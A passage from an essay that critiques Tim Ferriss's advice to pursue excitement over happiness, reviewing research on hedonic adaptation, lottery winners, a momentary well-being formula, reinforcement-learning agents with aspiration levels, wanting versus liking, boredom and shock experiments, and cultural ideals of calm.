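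Mauss and colleagues thought that pursuing happiness can backfire because it leads to disappointment. A student who badly wants high grades will be disappointed by a mediocre one, but the disappointment doesn't lower the grade. If he badly wants to be happy and isn't, the disappointment makes him even less happy. They predicted that this would happen mainly when life is going well. Someone who feels low after hearing of a friend's accident has an obvious explanation, but someone who feels low at her own birthday party may wonder what is wrong with her.

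They first surveyed 59 women in Denver, who rated statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me." Among women with relatively little recent stress, those who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale had a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling that was about 0.75 standard deviations lower, and life satisfaction that was 0.6 lower. Among women under high stress, both relationships were close to zero. Unhappiness might make people value happiness more, though it's hard to see why it would do so only in women with little stress. A more serious problem is that one of the seven statements was "I would like to be happier than I generally am," which unhappy people will tend to agree with whatever their values.

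Mauss and colleagues ran an experiment with another 69 women. Some read a fake newspaper article claiming that people who can make themselves happiest are more successful, healthy and popular. The others read a version that made the same claims about people who make accurate judgments. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a man coming home to an empty house after his wife's death.

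The article about happiness made women enjoy the skating clip less. It explained about 15% of the variation in their balance of feeling. They also gave lower ratings to some abstract shapes, an indirect sign of worse mood, and were more disappointed, at 3.1 on a nine-point scale against 1.7 for the other group. The article had no detectable effect on mood among women who watched the sad clip, even though it had made women try harder to feel good during both clips. Trying hard therefore doesn't seem to be enough to spoil one's mood.

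But only 35 women saw the skater, and the main result would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the article had no effect. Effects this large from reading a single paragraph often shrink in bigger samples. The experiment makes the disappointment explanation plausible but is too small to establish it. In *The pursuit of happiness can be lonely*, Mauss, Savino and colleagues suggest that striving for happiness can also damage people's connections with others when they treat happiness as a personal gain.

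Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* that the original questionnaire had mixed up two attitudes: aspiring to happiness, which means treating it as an important goal, and concern about happiness, which means judging how happy one is. Suppose two men at a wedding both want to enjoy it, and both notice that they are only fairly happy. One carries on with the evening, while the other decides that something must be wrong with him and feels bad about not being happier.

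In five samples totaling 1,815 people, Zerwas and colleagues found that concern about happiness was associated with lower well-being, both at the time and later, but aspiring to happiness was not. In daily diaries, the more concerned people also reported more bad feelings about their own feelings during pleasant events, which partly explained their lower well-being. Maike Luhmann and colleagues (2016) had earlier split the questionnaire into three parts and found that only one was consistently associated with lower well-being. None of these studies assigned people to worry about their happiness, so worry may partly result from low well-being. But the findings fit the film experiment, in which trying to feel good was harmless unless disappointment followed.

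If this is right, Mill was a little too strict. People can want very much to be happy without it backfiring, as long as they don't keep judging how happy they are. The disappointment mechanism also applies only to people who are judging their own happiness. A mother may be disappointed that her son isn't enjoying his party more, but that needn't make him less happy unless he notices. The paradox is therefore a much better objection to pursuing happiness for oneself than to pursuing it for other people.

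### Lottery winners and accident victims

The usual evidence that happiness fades is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 other people for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Psychologists use the term "hedonic adaptation", or the "hedonic treadmill", for the tendency of feelings to drift back towards their earlier level.

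The paralyzed accident victims in the study rated their happiness at 2.96, roughly a full point below the lottery winners, though people often retell the study as showing that the two groups end up equally happy. The victims had adapted better than most of us would expect, but clearly not completely. With only 22 winners in the sample, Brickman and his colleagues could easily have missed a moderate, lasting gain. They also had no measure of earlier happiness apart from what people remembered.

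Later surveys followed the same people for many years. Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon reviewed this work in 2006 and concluded that the treadmill theory needed substantial revision. In a large German survey, the boost from getting married faded within a few years on average, but widows took about seven years to get back near their earlier satisfaction. People who had lost their jobs remained less satisfied even after finding new ones. Over 17 years, life satisfaction changed significantly for about a quarter of respondents between the first five years and the last five. People also differ in their usual level of happiness, which is above neutral for most, and in how quickly they return to it.

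The best evidence on money comes from Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020). They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Because chance in effect assigned the money, the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, with no sign that the gain was wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were considerably smaller.

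That difference isn't surprising. Fifteen years later, a lottery winner who considers how her life is going can still be pleased that her house is paid off, but she doesn't feel a rush of joy whenever she comes home to it. Adaptation is therefore a bigger problem for people who aim for pleasant feelings than for people who aim to be satisfied with their lives. This distinction matters when people cite lottery winners as proof that nothing makes us happier.

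### A formula for happiness from minute to minute

Surveys show that feelings fade, but not how. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) looked for a formula for how happy people feel from moment to moment. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the players rated how happy they were at that moment from 0 to 100. The average player finished with £28.51 but was no happier than at the start. Average happiness went from 60 to 54, a change small enough to be chance.

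Happiness moved a great deal from one rating to the next, though, and this formula predicted about half of the movement:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the choices j from the first to the present one, t. CR is the sure amount, if the player took it. If the player gambled instead, EV is the gamble's expected value and RPE is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. The w's are weights that differ from person to person, with w₀ as a baseline. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 from five choices ago had 8% of the effect of £1 just received.

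A coin toss that pays £2 or nothing has an expected value of £1, so winning gives a prediction error of +£1 and losing gives −£1. In the experiments, prediction errors affected happiness more than expected values did. Losing the toss therefore leaves a player less happy than if it had never happened, even though she loses no money. The formula also complicates the old advice to expect little and avoid disappointment, because low expectations make good results more pleasant but the wait for them less pleasant. When Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of half the gambles in another version of the game, players were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value.

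The table shows, under two assumptions, the happiness of someone who receives £1 over and over. Her baseline is 50, the forgetting factor is 0.6, and each pound adds 10 points when it arrives. In the third column, each sure pound counts in full, as in the formula. In the last column, only surprise counts, and her expectation moves halfway to £1 after each payment. She expects nothing at first, so the surprises are worth £1, then 50p, then 25p, and so on.

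| Payment | Total received | Happiness if sure rewards count | Happiness if only surprise counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | £2 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| 3 | £3 | 69.6 | 59.1 |
| 5 | £5 | 73.1 | 54.7 |
| 10 | £10 | 74.8 | 50.5 |

The payments stop raising her happiness in both cases. If sure rewards count, her happiness levels off at about 75 and stays there as long as the payments continue. If only surprise counts, it is back where it started by the tenth payment. When an eleventh payment fails to arrive, it drops to about 40, lower than if she had never been paid.

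Only the last column describes a true treadmill, and the experiment doesn't show one. Players could see the odds on the screen, so they didn't have to learn what to expect, and the sure amounts did make them happier. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that where conditions change, people would keep updating their expectations and so adapt to lasting improvements. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it applies a result about the last few minutes of a gambling game to years of a person's life.

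The result has held up well within the game. In a smartphone version with 18,420 players, average earnings again rose but happiness did not. A preregistered replication from 2021 mostly confirmed the findings, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability. Happiness followed errors in players' estimates of how likely a reward was, which they needed to learn from to choose well. This evidence suggests that happiness in the moment depends more on what people are learning than on how much they are getting.

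### What dissatisfaction might be for

A common explanation for why we stop enjoying the things we worked for is that animals that stayed content would stop looking for food. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) tested this idea with simulated agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

An agent of this kind moves around a grid, receives rewards, and gradually learns which moves pay off. Dubey and colleagues distinguished the objective reward, which measures how well the agent is really doing, from the subjective reward that it learns from. The subjective reward was a weighted mixture of three quantities:

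- the objective reward itself
- the objective reward minus what the agent had learned to expect from that move, which imitates habituation
- the objective reward minus a fixed aspiration level, which imitates comparison with a standard

They then searched for the weights and aspiration levels that earned the most objective reward. In the simplest grid, which had 49 squares and food in one corner, an agent that learned only from comparison collected an average of about 2,097 units of food reward over its lifetime, while one that learned only from the objective reward collected about 1,322.

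A corridor of four squares with food on the last one shows why. An ordinary agent gets no reward on the empty squares, so it has no reason to prefer going forward to going back, and it wanders until it finds the food by luck. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 subtracts that amount from each reward, so an empty square yields 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. It learns a negative value for every empty square it has visited, while unvisited squares still have a value of zero, so it moves forward to the food. The food yields 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is just enough to keep it there.

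Habituation was most useful when the food moved, because an agent that has never learned to value a place too highly can give it up sooner. The ordinary agent had learned to value the old location so highly that it kept returning to an empty square, and it averaged 840 units. An agent with comparison alone averaged 2,669, and one with both comparison and habituation averaged 2,846.

Dubey and colleagues also treated subjective reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and by that measure these advantages have drawbacks. When ten options gave nearly equal rewards, comparison didn't help the agents choose better, and it lowered their subjective reward throughout. When the best option kept changing, the most successful strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. The agent earned more and more, but its subjective reward kept falling. In a large grid where food was scarce, some agents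 came to avoid the food because reaching it sent them back to a starting square they had learned to value very negatively.

These results explain why evolution might have left us hard to satisfy, but they are weaker evidence that a good learner has to be hard to satisfy. In one of the simpler tasks, the comparing agents did worse than a standard algorithm that has no aspiration level and explores by favoring options it is still uncertain about. The designers also chose the best aspiration level for each environment in advance, which nobody can do for a person. If we could redesign our own minds, curiosity might prompt much of the exploration that dissatisfaction prompts now.

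### Could life improve fast enough?

In "Continuous Improvement", a post on fun theory, Yudkowsky wrote that if we adapt to everything good, people with enough control over their own brains could simply delete this habituation, at least for good events. He was reluctant to do so because good events may owe part of their quality to the contrast with less good ones, and because deleting habituation seemed to him "perilously close to tampering with Boredom itself". One commenter replied that boredom and habituation are different. A bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, whereas a habituated person gets a new book every day and no longer thinks "new fun!" Perhaps we could remove habituation and keep boredom.

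Yudkowsky prefers to see what changing the environment can do before tampering with minds, so he asked whether life could keep improving forever, fast enough that nobody got used to it.

He jokingly supposed that an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters and that you want each year's best to beat the previous year's by 10%. In less than 1,200 years, the chemicals would weigh as much as 100 million suns and collapse into a black hole. Storing pleasure in the brain as a number would avoid the black hole, but the standard 64-bit format goes up only to about 10³⁰⁸, and growth of 10% a year would exceed that within 7,500 years. It is also unclear whether writing a larger number in someone's brain would make them enjoy anything more.

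His more serious estimate assumes that the amount of fun a mind can have is proportional to the cube of its size, and that people demand 2% more fun every year. Fun then has to grow tenfold about every 116 years, so the mind has to grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so after eighty tenfold steps, or about 28,000 years, the mind would have used them all.

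Even this estimate is generous, because it starts from a mind made of one atom. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold steps, or around 19,000 years. Light takes longer than that to cross our galaxy, so most of the universe's atoms would be out of reach. These corrections matter little to the argument, because steady percentage growth uses up any finite stock surprisingly soon.

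The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. Yudkowsky took this seriously and imagined a memory card listing 10,000 simple computer programs, each the longest-running of its size, a list that no known method could compute. He said he would understand a mathematician who valued the card above the rest of the universe. But the mathematician would need an enormous amount of computing power to enjoy the card's contents, so the fun would still take up physical space.

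A great deal therefore depends on whether we need a percentage improvement each year or would be content with a fixed amount. Yudkowsky suspects we need a percentage because of Weber's law, the finding that the smallest change people notice is usually a fixed fraction of what is already there. For example, people easily notice one more candle in a room with two, but not in a room with two hundred. He calculates that if a fixed amount is enough, a mind could keep growing until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology.

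If only surprise counts, and the woman with the regular payments now gets £1 more each time, her expectation stays about £2 behind and every payment is a pleasant surprise. The payments don't need to grow by a constant percentage. But this works only because she never notices the pattern. If she learns to expect the increase, the surprise disappears, and making the increases larger helps only until she learns to expect that too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same objection, that we get used to the growth rate and then to the growth rate of the growth rate. If happiness depended only on surprise, no rate of improvement would keep a good enough forecaster happy. The commenter suggested a life that goes up and down at random, with a memory poor enough to keep the ups enjoyable.

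Yudkowsky had fewer scruples about removing the hedonic set point, the largely genetic level of happiness to which each person is said to return. He cited studies of twins suggesting that genes might account for up to 80% of the differences in happiness between people. He wrote that he would delete the set point "without a qualm" if no improvement in our surroundings could ever make much difference to how we feel. Pearce's proposal to raise the whole range of feeling has the same purpose, and would amount to raising w₀ in Rutledge's formula.

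The 80% figure is high, and later reviews of twin studies put it closer to 40%. Even a high figure wouldn't show that circumstances have no effect on happiness. Height is mostly genetic, but better food made whole populations taller. The German and Swedish surveys suggest we aren't in the situation that Yudkowsky thought would justify deleting anything.

### Does excitement fade too?

People who pursue excitement can be disappointed in the same way as people who pursue happiness, because excitement is also a feeling. Mauss and colleagues predict that any goal of feeling a certain way can backfire. A man on safari who keeps asking himself whether he is excited enough may well find that he isn't. Ferriss's question about what would excite you is safer because it directs your attention to the safari.

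Adaptation is probably the bigger problem. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines hearing on 1 January that you have won a billion dollars, receiving the money on 1 February, and starting to spend it on 1 March. He guesses that 1 January will be the best day of your life and 1 February will be merely nice, because you knew the money was coming. But he thinks you will still enjoy the Ferrari and the wonderful dinner you buy on 1 March, even though you expected those too. He infers that some happiness disappears when we can predict its cause, while some, like the pleasure of birthday cake, doesn't. Alexander calls this "very conjectural", but it fits the finding that sure rewards and surprises both made Rutledge's players happier.

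If he is right, excitement is more vulnerable than most other pleasures, because it is often a response to the news that something good is going to happen, and the news doesn't stay new. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* reports that surprise increases the value people get from looking forward to a reward, which would explain why the phone call from the lottery is so thrilling. Alexander's other examples fade as well. Passionate love lasts from a few months to a few years, even in couples who go on to be happy for decades. Patients who start taking stimulants every day often feel euphoric for up to a week, then the euphoria fades and the drug just helps them concentrate.

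But some excitement does come back. Children get very excited about Christmas every year, even though they know exactly when it is coming. Alexander notes that a long break from stimulants can sometimes restore the euphoria for a few days. Excitement may need gaps. If so, a person could have it regularly but not constantly. Nobody has tested this over a lifetime, and children at Christmas are not a representative sample.

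The other way to keep excitement from fading is for events to stay unpredictable. Alexander describes a patient who kept going back to an abusive girlfriend, although his life improved each time he left her. He found her more exciting than anyone else because on any given day she might adore him or try to kill him, so if Ferriss had asked what would excite him, his honest answer would have been his girlfriend.

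## Excitement as a replacement for happiness

Ferriss calls excitement a synonym for happiness, but he also wants it to replace happiness, which only makes sense if the two differ. Psychologists usually distinguish feelings with a model that James Russell proposed in 1980. It places each feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how alert or sleepy the person is). Psychologists call the model the circumplex because feelings plotted this way form a rough circle.

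Excitement, calm and happiness are all pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal, calm is low, and happiness, in the narrow sense used here, is neither. If eight kinds of feeling are spaced equally around the circle, we can work out how far each one is from happiness.

| Feeling | Valence | Arousal | Angle from "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | pleasant | middling | 0° |
| Excited | pleasant | high | 45° |
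| Calm | pleasant | low | 45° |
| Alert | neutral | high | 90° |
| Sleepy | neutral | low | 90° |
| Distressed | unpleasant | high | 135° |
| Dull | unpleasant | low | 135° |
| Sad | unpleasant | middling | 180° |

On the idealised circle, calm is exactly as close to happiness as excitement is, so if excitement can be called a synonym for happiness, calm can too. Real questionnaire answers don't fit the circle this neatly.

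Feelings on opposite sides of the circle, such as happiness and sadness, tend to exclude each other. Feelings at right angles, such as excitement and distress, are roughly independent, as LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024) stress in *There is no happiness in positive affect*. Someone opening a restaurant can easily feel a lot of both in the same week. LaRowe and colleagues also warn that a popular questionnaire measures "positive affect" with words like "enthusiastic" and "active", which are closer to excitement than to happiness. They checked 140 articles, and over half of those that used this version of the model showed signs of taking "positive affect" to mean any pleasant feeling. So a study that seems to show the benefits of happiness may instead show the benefits of excitement.

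Two measurements can't capture every difference between emotions, since fear and anger score nearly the same on both. Suppose Tom is at the airport to meet his sister, who has lived abroad for three years. He is excited. Anticipation is part of this, but people also anticipate unpleasant things, such as a root canal. When she comes through the doors he feels joy, which is about something that has happened. Later, at home with her, he feels contentment and wants nothing more. If her flight had disappeared from the arrivals board, his heart would have pounded just as hard as it did when he was excited, but with fear. Fear and excitement are close enough that relabelling one as the other can help. Alison Wood Brooks reported in 2014 that people who said "I am excited" before a karaoke test sang more accurately than people who said "I am anxious". If Tom has been longing for a cigarette since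 he parked the car, he is also feeling craving, which can feel horrible and needn't lead to any enjoyment.

### Wanting without liking

Excitement about something usually comes with a desire for it and a feeling that we'll enjoy it, but that feeling is less reliable than it seems. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, distinguish "liking", the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it has on attention and behaviour. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull can occur without any conscious desire.

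In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as babies do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

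The human evidence supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients who have become apathetic about most rewards still give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of the patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients crave a dopamine-boosting medicine and take far more than prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

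The most extreme case is a rat that wants something painful. Rats normally touch an electrified rod once or twice and then avoid it. When experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala each time a rat encountered the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Most addiction is less extreme. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

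Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory here, and others think that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. A rat's lip-licking is also an indirect measure of pleasure. But a critic of Ferriss needs to show only that people can want something badly without enjoying it as much, and the Parkinson's patients are fairly direct evidence of that.

Excitement is a conscious, pleasant feeling, so it isn't the same as "wanting", but people mostly feel it before they get a reward. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* associates the anticipation of a reward with "wanting" and the outcome with "liking". People's excitement is therefore probably a better guide to how hard they will pursue something than to how much they will enjoy it. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the brain circuits for "liking"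 are small and fragile compared with those for "wanting", which may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. If so, people who follow their excitement should expect to be disappointed fairly often.

### Ferriss's argument step by step

Ferriss gives an argument for excitement as well as a recommendation. With one unstated step filled in, it goes like this:

1. "Happiness" is too ambiguous to aim at, and a bottle of wine can buy it.
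2. Happiness and sadness are two sides of the same coin, as love and hate are. People who cry from happiness illustrate this.
3. The opposite of love is indifference, and in the same way the opposite of happiness is boredom.
4. The opposite of boredom is excitement. (Ferriss doesn't spell this out.)
5. So excitement is the practical thing to aim at.

Ferriss is right that "happiness" is ambiguous, but a writer can fix that by saying which meaning they intend. "Exciting" is hardly more precise. An exciting job may be one that makes your heart race or one that just sounds impressive, and Ferriss adds to the confusion by treating "passion" and "bliss" as further names for the same thing. Excitement is also no harder to buy than happiness, since a roller coaster ticket costs about as much as a decent bottle of wine.

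The coin is a puzzling image, because heads and tails are opposites. People do sometimes cry from happiness, and they can even feel happy and sad at once. Jeff Larsen and colleagues found in 2001 that feeling both was more common on graduation day and after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set partly in a concentration camp. But those are unusual occasions, and in ordinary reports of mood, happiness and sadness have a moderate to strong negative correlation, as we'd expect of opposites.

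The argument goes wrong in its use of the word "opposite", which can mean the other end of a scale, as cold is the opposite of hot, or the absence of something, as silence is the opposite of noise. Hate is at the other end of the scale from love, while indifference is the absence of both. Similarly, somebody with neither happiness nor sadness feels nothing much, like a patient under anaesthetic. Boredom isn't this absence, because it is unpleasant and the bored person badly wants something to do.

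To get from boredom to excitement, Ferriss has to go back to the other meaning of "opposite", the far end of a scale. Russell's circle gives this step some support by putting excitement directly opposite dullness, and *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* describes the arousal scale as running from "bored" to "excited". That description isn't quite right, since a bored child on a long drive may be restless enough to kick the seat in front. Still, if "opposite" keeps a single meaning throughout, the opposite of the opposite of happiness is happiness, not excitement.

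Getting rid of boredom doesn't guarantee excitement. A watchmaker absorbed in a repair is neither bored nor excited, and the same is true of an old man enjoying the sun on a bench. People who aren't bored can also be having a terrible time, like a widow at her husband's funeral, so we learn very little about how well someone's life is going from knowing that they aren't bored.

### How bad is boredom?

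Excitement could still be good advice if boredom is as bad as Ferriss believes. *Challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014) provides the most famous evidence. Students were left alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and asked to entertain themselves with their thoughts. Their average enjoyment was about 5.1 on a nine-point scale. In a small comparison at home, people who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.9, compared with 3.2 for those who could only think.

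In the electric shock experiment, students first tried a shock, and 42 of them said they would pay to avoid having it again. During a 15-minute thinking period, they could press a button to receive the same shock. Of the 42, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to shock themselves.

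Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reexamined the data and found less dramatic results. The midpoint of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so the average student found thinking at least passable. Students rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant, at 4.1 on a scale where 5 was neutral. Those who shocked themselves had enjoyed thinking no less than those who didn't. When asked why they had done it, 14 of the 18 mentioned curiosity and four mentioned boredom. In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) said that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by the data. This shows that they hadn't set out to prove that thinking is miserable, but it doesn't explain why students shocked themselves.

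In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), Andreas Eder and colleagues tested the explanations against each other. They adjusted the shock for each person so that it was slightly painful, then offered buttons for weaker, familiar, stronger and random shocks. Of the 70 people, 62 shocked themselves and most tried every button, although people who only wanted a distraction from their thoughts should have chosen the weakest shock. In another experiment, one of the buttons did nothing, and 30 of 34 people still gave themselves shocks. Helping people to think pleasant thoughts made no detectable difference.

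Curiosity fits these results better than escape does. In one experiment people tried all the shocks beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity, and 47 of 59 then shocked themselves, a lower share than the earlier 62 of 70. This evidence is weaker than Eder and colleagues make it sound. They seem to have tested the drop as if the earlier figure were exact. If we allow for chance in both groups, a drop this large would occur about one time in ten even if trying the shocks first had no effect.

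So the shock experiments aren't good evidence that boredom is terrible. They do show that people with nothing to do will accept some pain for the sake of something to feel or find out, which is part of Ferriss's point. But the shocks didn't make the time exciting. Participants in three of Eder's experiments rated it at about 3 out of 9 for excitement. And we can't learn much from a quarter of an hour in a laboratory about twenty years in a dull job, the sort of boredom Ferriss's friends worried about.

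### Who wants to be excited?

People differ a good deal in how they would ideally like to feel, but Ferriss writes as if everyone wants excitement. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, has spent two decades asking people about their ideal feelings. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), Tsai, Knutson and Fung had European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese rate how often they actually felt various emotions and how often they would like to. All the groups wanted to feel good, but they differed in which good feelings they wanted. Both American groups valued excitement and similar feelings more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong Chinese and the Asian Americans valued calm more than the European Americans did.

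*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 datasets with more than 31,000 participants and found that European Americans still valued excited feelings more than East Asians and East Asian Americans did. Cultures differed more in how people wanted to feel than in how they actually felt. European Americans also came to value calm feelings more over the twenty years the data covered, so these ideals can change within a generation.

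Part of the explanation may be that people have different goals in dealing with others. In a survey and three experiments, Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) found that people who want to influence others tend to value excitement, while those who want to adjust to others tend to value calm. For example, a salesman needs energy to persuade a stranger, whereas a guest trying to fit in with an unfamiliar household does better to stay calm and watch. If this is right, it helps explain why excitement appealed to an American entrepreneur writing for people who wanted to start companies.

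What people mean by happiness also varies with age. In 2011 Cassie Mogilner, Sepandar Kamvar and Jennifer Aaker analysed feelings reported on 12 million personal blogs, then ran surveys and experiments. Younger people tended to associate happiness with excitement, and older people with peacefulness. Mogilner and her colleagues attributed the shift to older people paying more attention to the present and less to the future. This supports Ferriss's complaint that "happiness" is ambiguous, but it also suggests that many people in their twenties already use the word to mean excitement, his proposed replacement. Ferriss was about thirty when the book came out, and eleven years later he was describing happiness as inner peace.

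Ferriss offers excitement as the "cure-all", but many people have thought about how they want to feel and prefer something else. That doesn't show that calm is better than excitement, because people can be wrong about what would be good for them, and everyone in a culture can learn the same mistake.

### The case for tranquillity

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) was a hedonist, but he would have found Ferriss's advice bizarre. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he defines pleasure as freedom from bodily pain and mental distress, which he says drinking parties and expensive fish don't produce. He distinguished the pleasure of drinking when you are thirsty from the pleasure of no longer being thirsty, and thought the second was what mattered. He claimed that once all pain is gone, further pleasures can add variety to your life but can't make it more pleasant.

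A rival school of hedonists, the Cyrenaics, objected that being free from pain is no more a pleasure than being asleep. They had a point, since Tom seems to feel more pleasure when his sister comes through the doors than he did while waiting, even if nothing was hurting him then. But Epicurus didn't recommend a life of sleep. He lived in a garden outside Athens and talked philosophy with his friends. And because boredom is a trouble of the mind, a bored person hasn't reached the condition Epicurus recommended. He and Ferriss agree that boredom is bad but draw opposite conclusions about how to live.

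Calm also has a practical advantage, since anyone who lives for excitement needs a steady supply of things to look forward to. In *On Tranquillity of Mind*, the Roman Stoic Seneca described where this leads. Restless rich men go to the elegant resorts of Campania, tire of luxury and set off for wild country. Then they miss civilisation and look for a pleasant town, and finally they hurry back to Rome because they miss the noise of the crowd at the games. Seneca thought such people were trying to escape from themselves and never could. He recommended good friends and useful work that suits one's abilities, rather than inactivity.

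Making tranquillity the only aim is a problem because nearly everything people care about threatens it. Epicurus told his followers to stay out of politics. By the same reasoning, they should think twice about having children, because raising toddlers usually disturbs parents' peace of mind. Tranquillity is also a feeling, so people could achieve this aim by taking a strong enough sedative.

### The gambler, the manic patient and the endless game

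The same objection applies at least as strongly to excitement. A pill that could simulate the joy of discovery could simulate excitement too, and somebody in an experience machine could be thrilled all day. So as an account of what is worth having for its own sake, excitement has every problem that pleasure has. It also leaves out the pleasure of a quiet evening with friends, which a hedonist can count. Ferriss might answer that he means excitement about things that are really happening, but then he values more than the feeling.

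Gambling is a useful test because we can calculate the price of the excitement. A European roulette wheel has 37 numbers, 18 of them red. Someone who bets £10 on red loses an average of 27p per spin, or about £11 an hour at 40 spins an hour. If she loves every minute, there is nothing wrong with this, and it is cheaper than many concerts. But she may keep playing after she has stopped loving it. Uncertainty seems to strengthen "wanting". Rats, for instance, find a signal that predicts food half the time more attractive than one that always predicts it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this may be especially relevant to gambling addiction.

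Ferriss could say that a ruined gambler's life will be less exciting in the long run, and he'd often be right. But suppose a benefactor secretly pays all the gambler's debts and she keeps playing for forty years, thrilled by every spin, with nobody else harmed. If excitement were the only thing worth having for its own sake, she would have done about as well as anyone can, but most of her friends would think she had missed nearly everything worth having.

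Mania is a harder case, because the excitement attaches to whatever comes along. In a manic episode of bipolar disorder, a person may sleep two hours a night, feel wonderful and start a dozen projects that all seem brilliant. The enjoyment is real, even if the projects are not as good as they seem. Kay Redfield Jamison, a psychologist who has the illness, describes in *An Unquiet Mind* (1995) how she bought twelve snakebite kits during one episode, convinced that it was urgent and important, and how much she missed the highs when she took lithium.

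Mania may be an unfair test of excitement as a goal, because it often brings irritability and is frequently followed by depression. But someone with a mild, permanent form that caused neither would be as excited by snakebite kits as by her work. Asking what would excite her would no longer help her decide anything, because excitement helps people choose only if it varies with the options.

The last case has neither the drawbacks nor the illness of the earlier ones. A tennis player wins the most thrilling final of her life on the last point. She then forgets the match and plays it again, just as thrilled as before, and this repeats for ever. She never gets bored or used to it. Her life is more exciting than almost any we could plan for her, but she never makes a friend she can remember or learns anything she didn't know before the match.

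A hedonist can insist that this is a wonderful life, and the story doesn't prove him wrong. But anyone who would prefer a more varied life with fewer thrills must care about something besides excitement. Ferriss recommended interesting things over enviable ones, so he would probably prefer the varied life.

### Excitement as a clue

A more modest version of the advice survives these cases. It treats excitement as a guide to what we should pursue, not as the goal itself. Graham Mann, who writes a personal newsletter, asks readers in *Excitement is a better compass than happiness* what they would work on this month if they treated excitement as "useful evidence". He hopes they will find an ordinary week with enough energy, autonomy, challenge and connection that they don't keep needing to escape it. Mann offers no data, but the idea is sensible. Someone who has spent years asking what they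 ought to want may answer more honestly when asked what would excite them.

How good the evidence is depends on how often excitement misleads. Suppose Priya is looking at possible careers, one in five of which would really suit her, and she gets excited about 80% of those that would suit her and 30% of those that wouldn't. These numbers are invented, but they aren't unreasonable. Out of 100 careers, she will be excited about 16 of the 20 good ones and 24 of the 80 bad ones. So a career that excites her has a 16 in 40 chance of suiting her, or 40%. That is twice the chance she would have if she picked at random, and much better than the 7% chance for a career that doesn't excite her. But the career is still more likely than not to be wrong for her. Priya should find out more about the careers that excite her, but she shouldn't quit her job just because she is excited.

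Excitement can mislead us in predictable ways. Anything uncertain will seem more attractive than it deserves, and people with something to sell know this. New things have a similar advantage. If a man is thrilled to sign up for a marathon, he has learned that he likes the idea of being a marathon runner, but he still knows little about whether he will like running in the rain in February.

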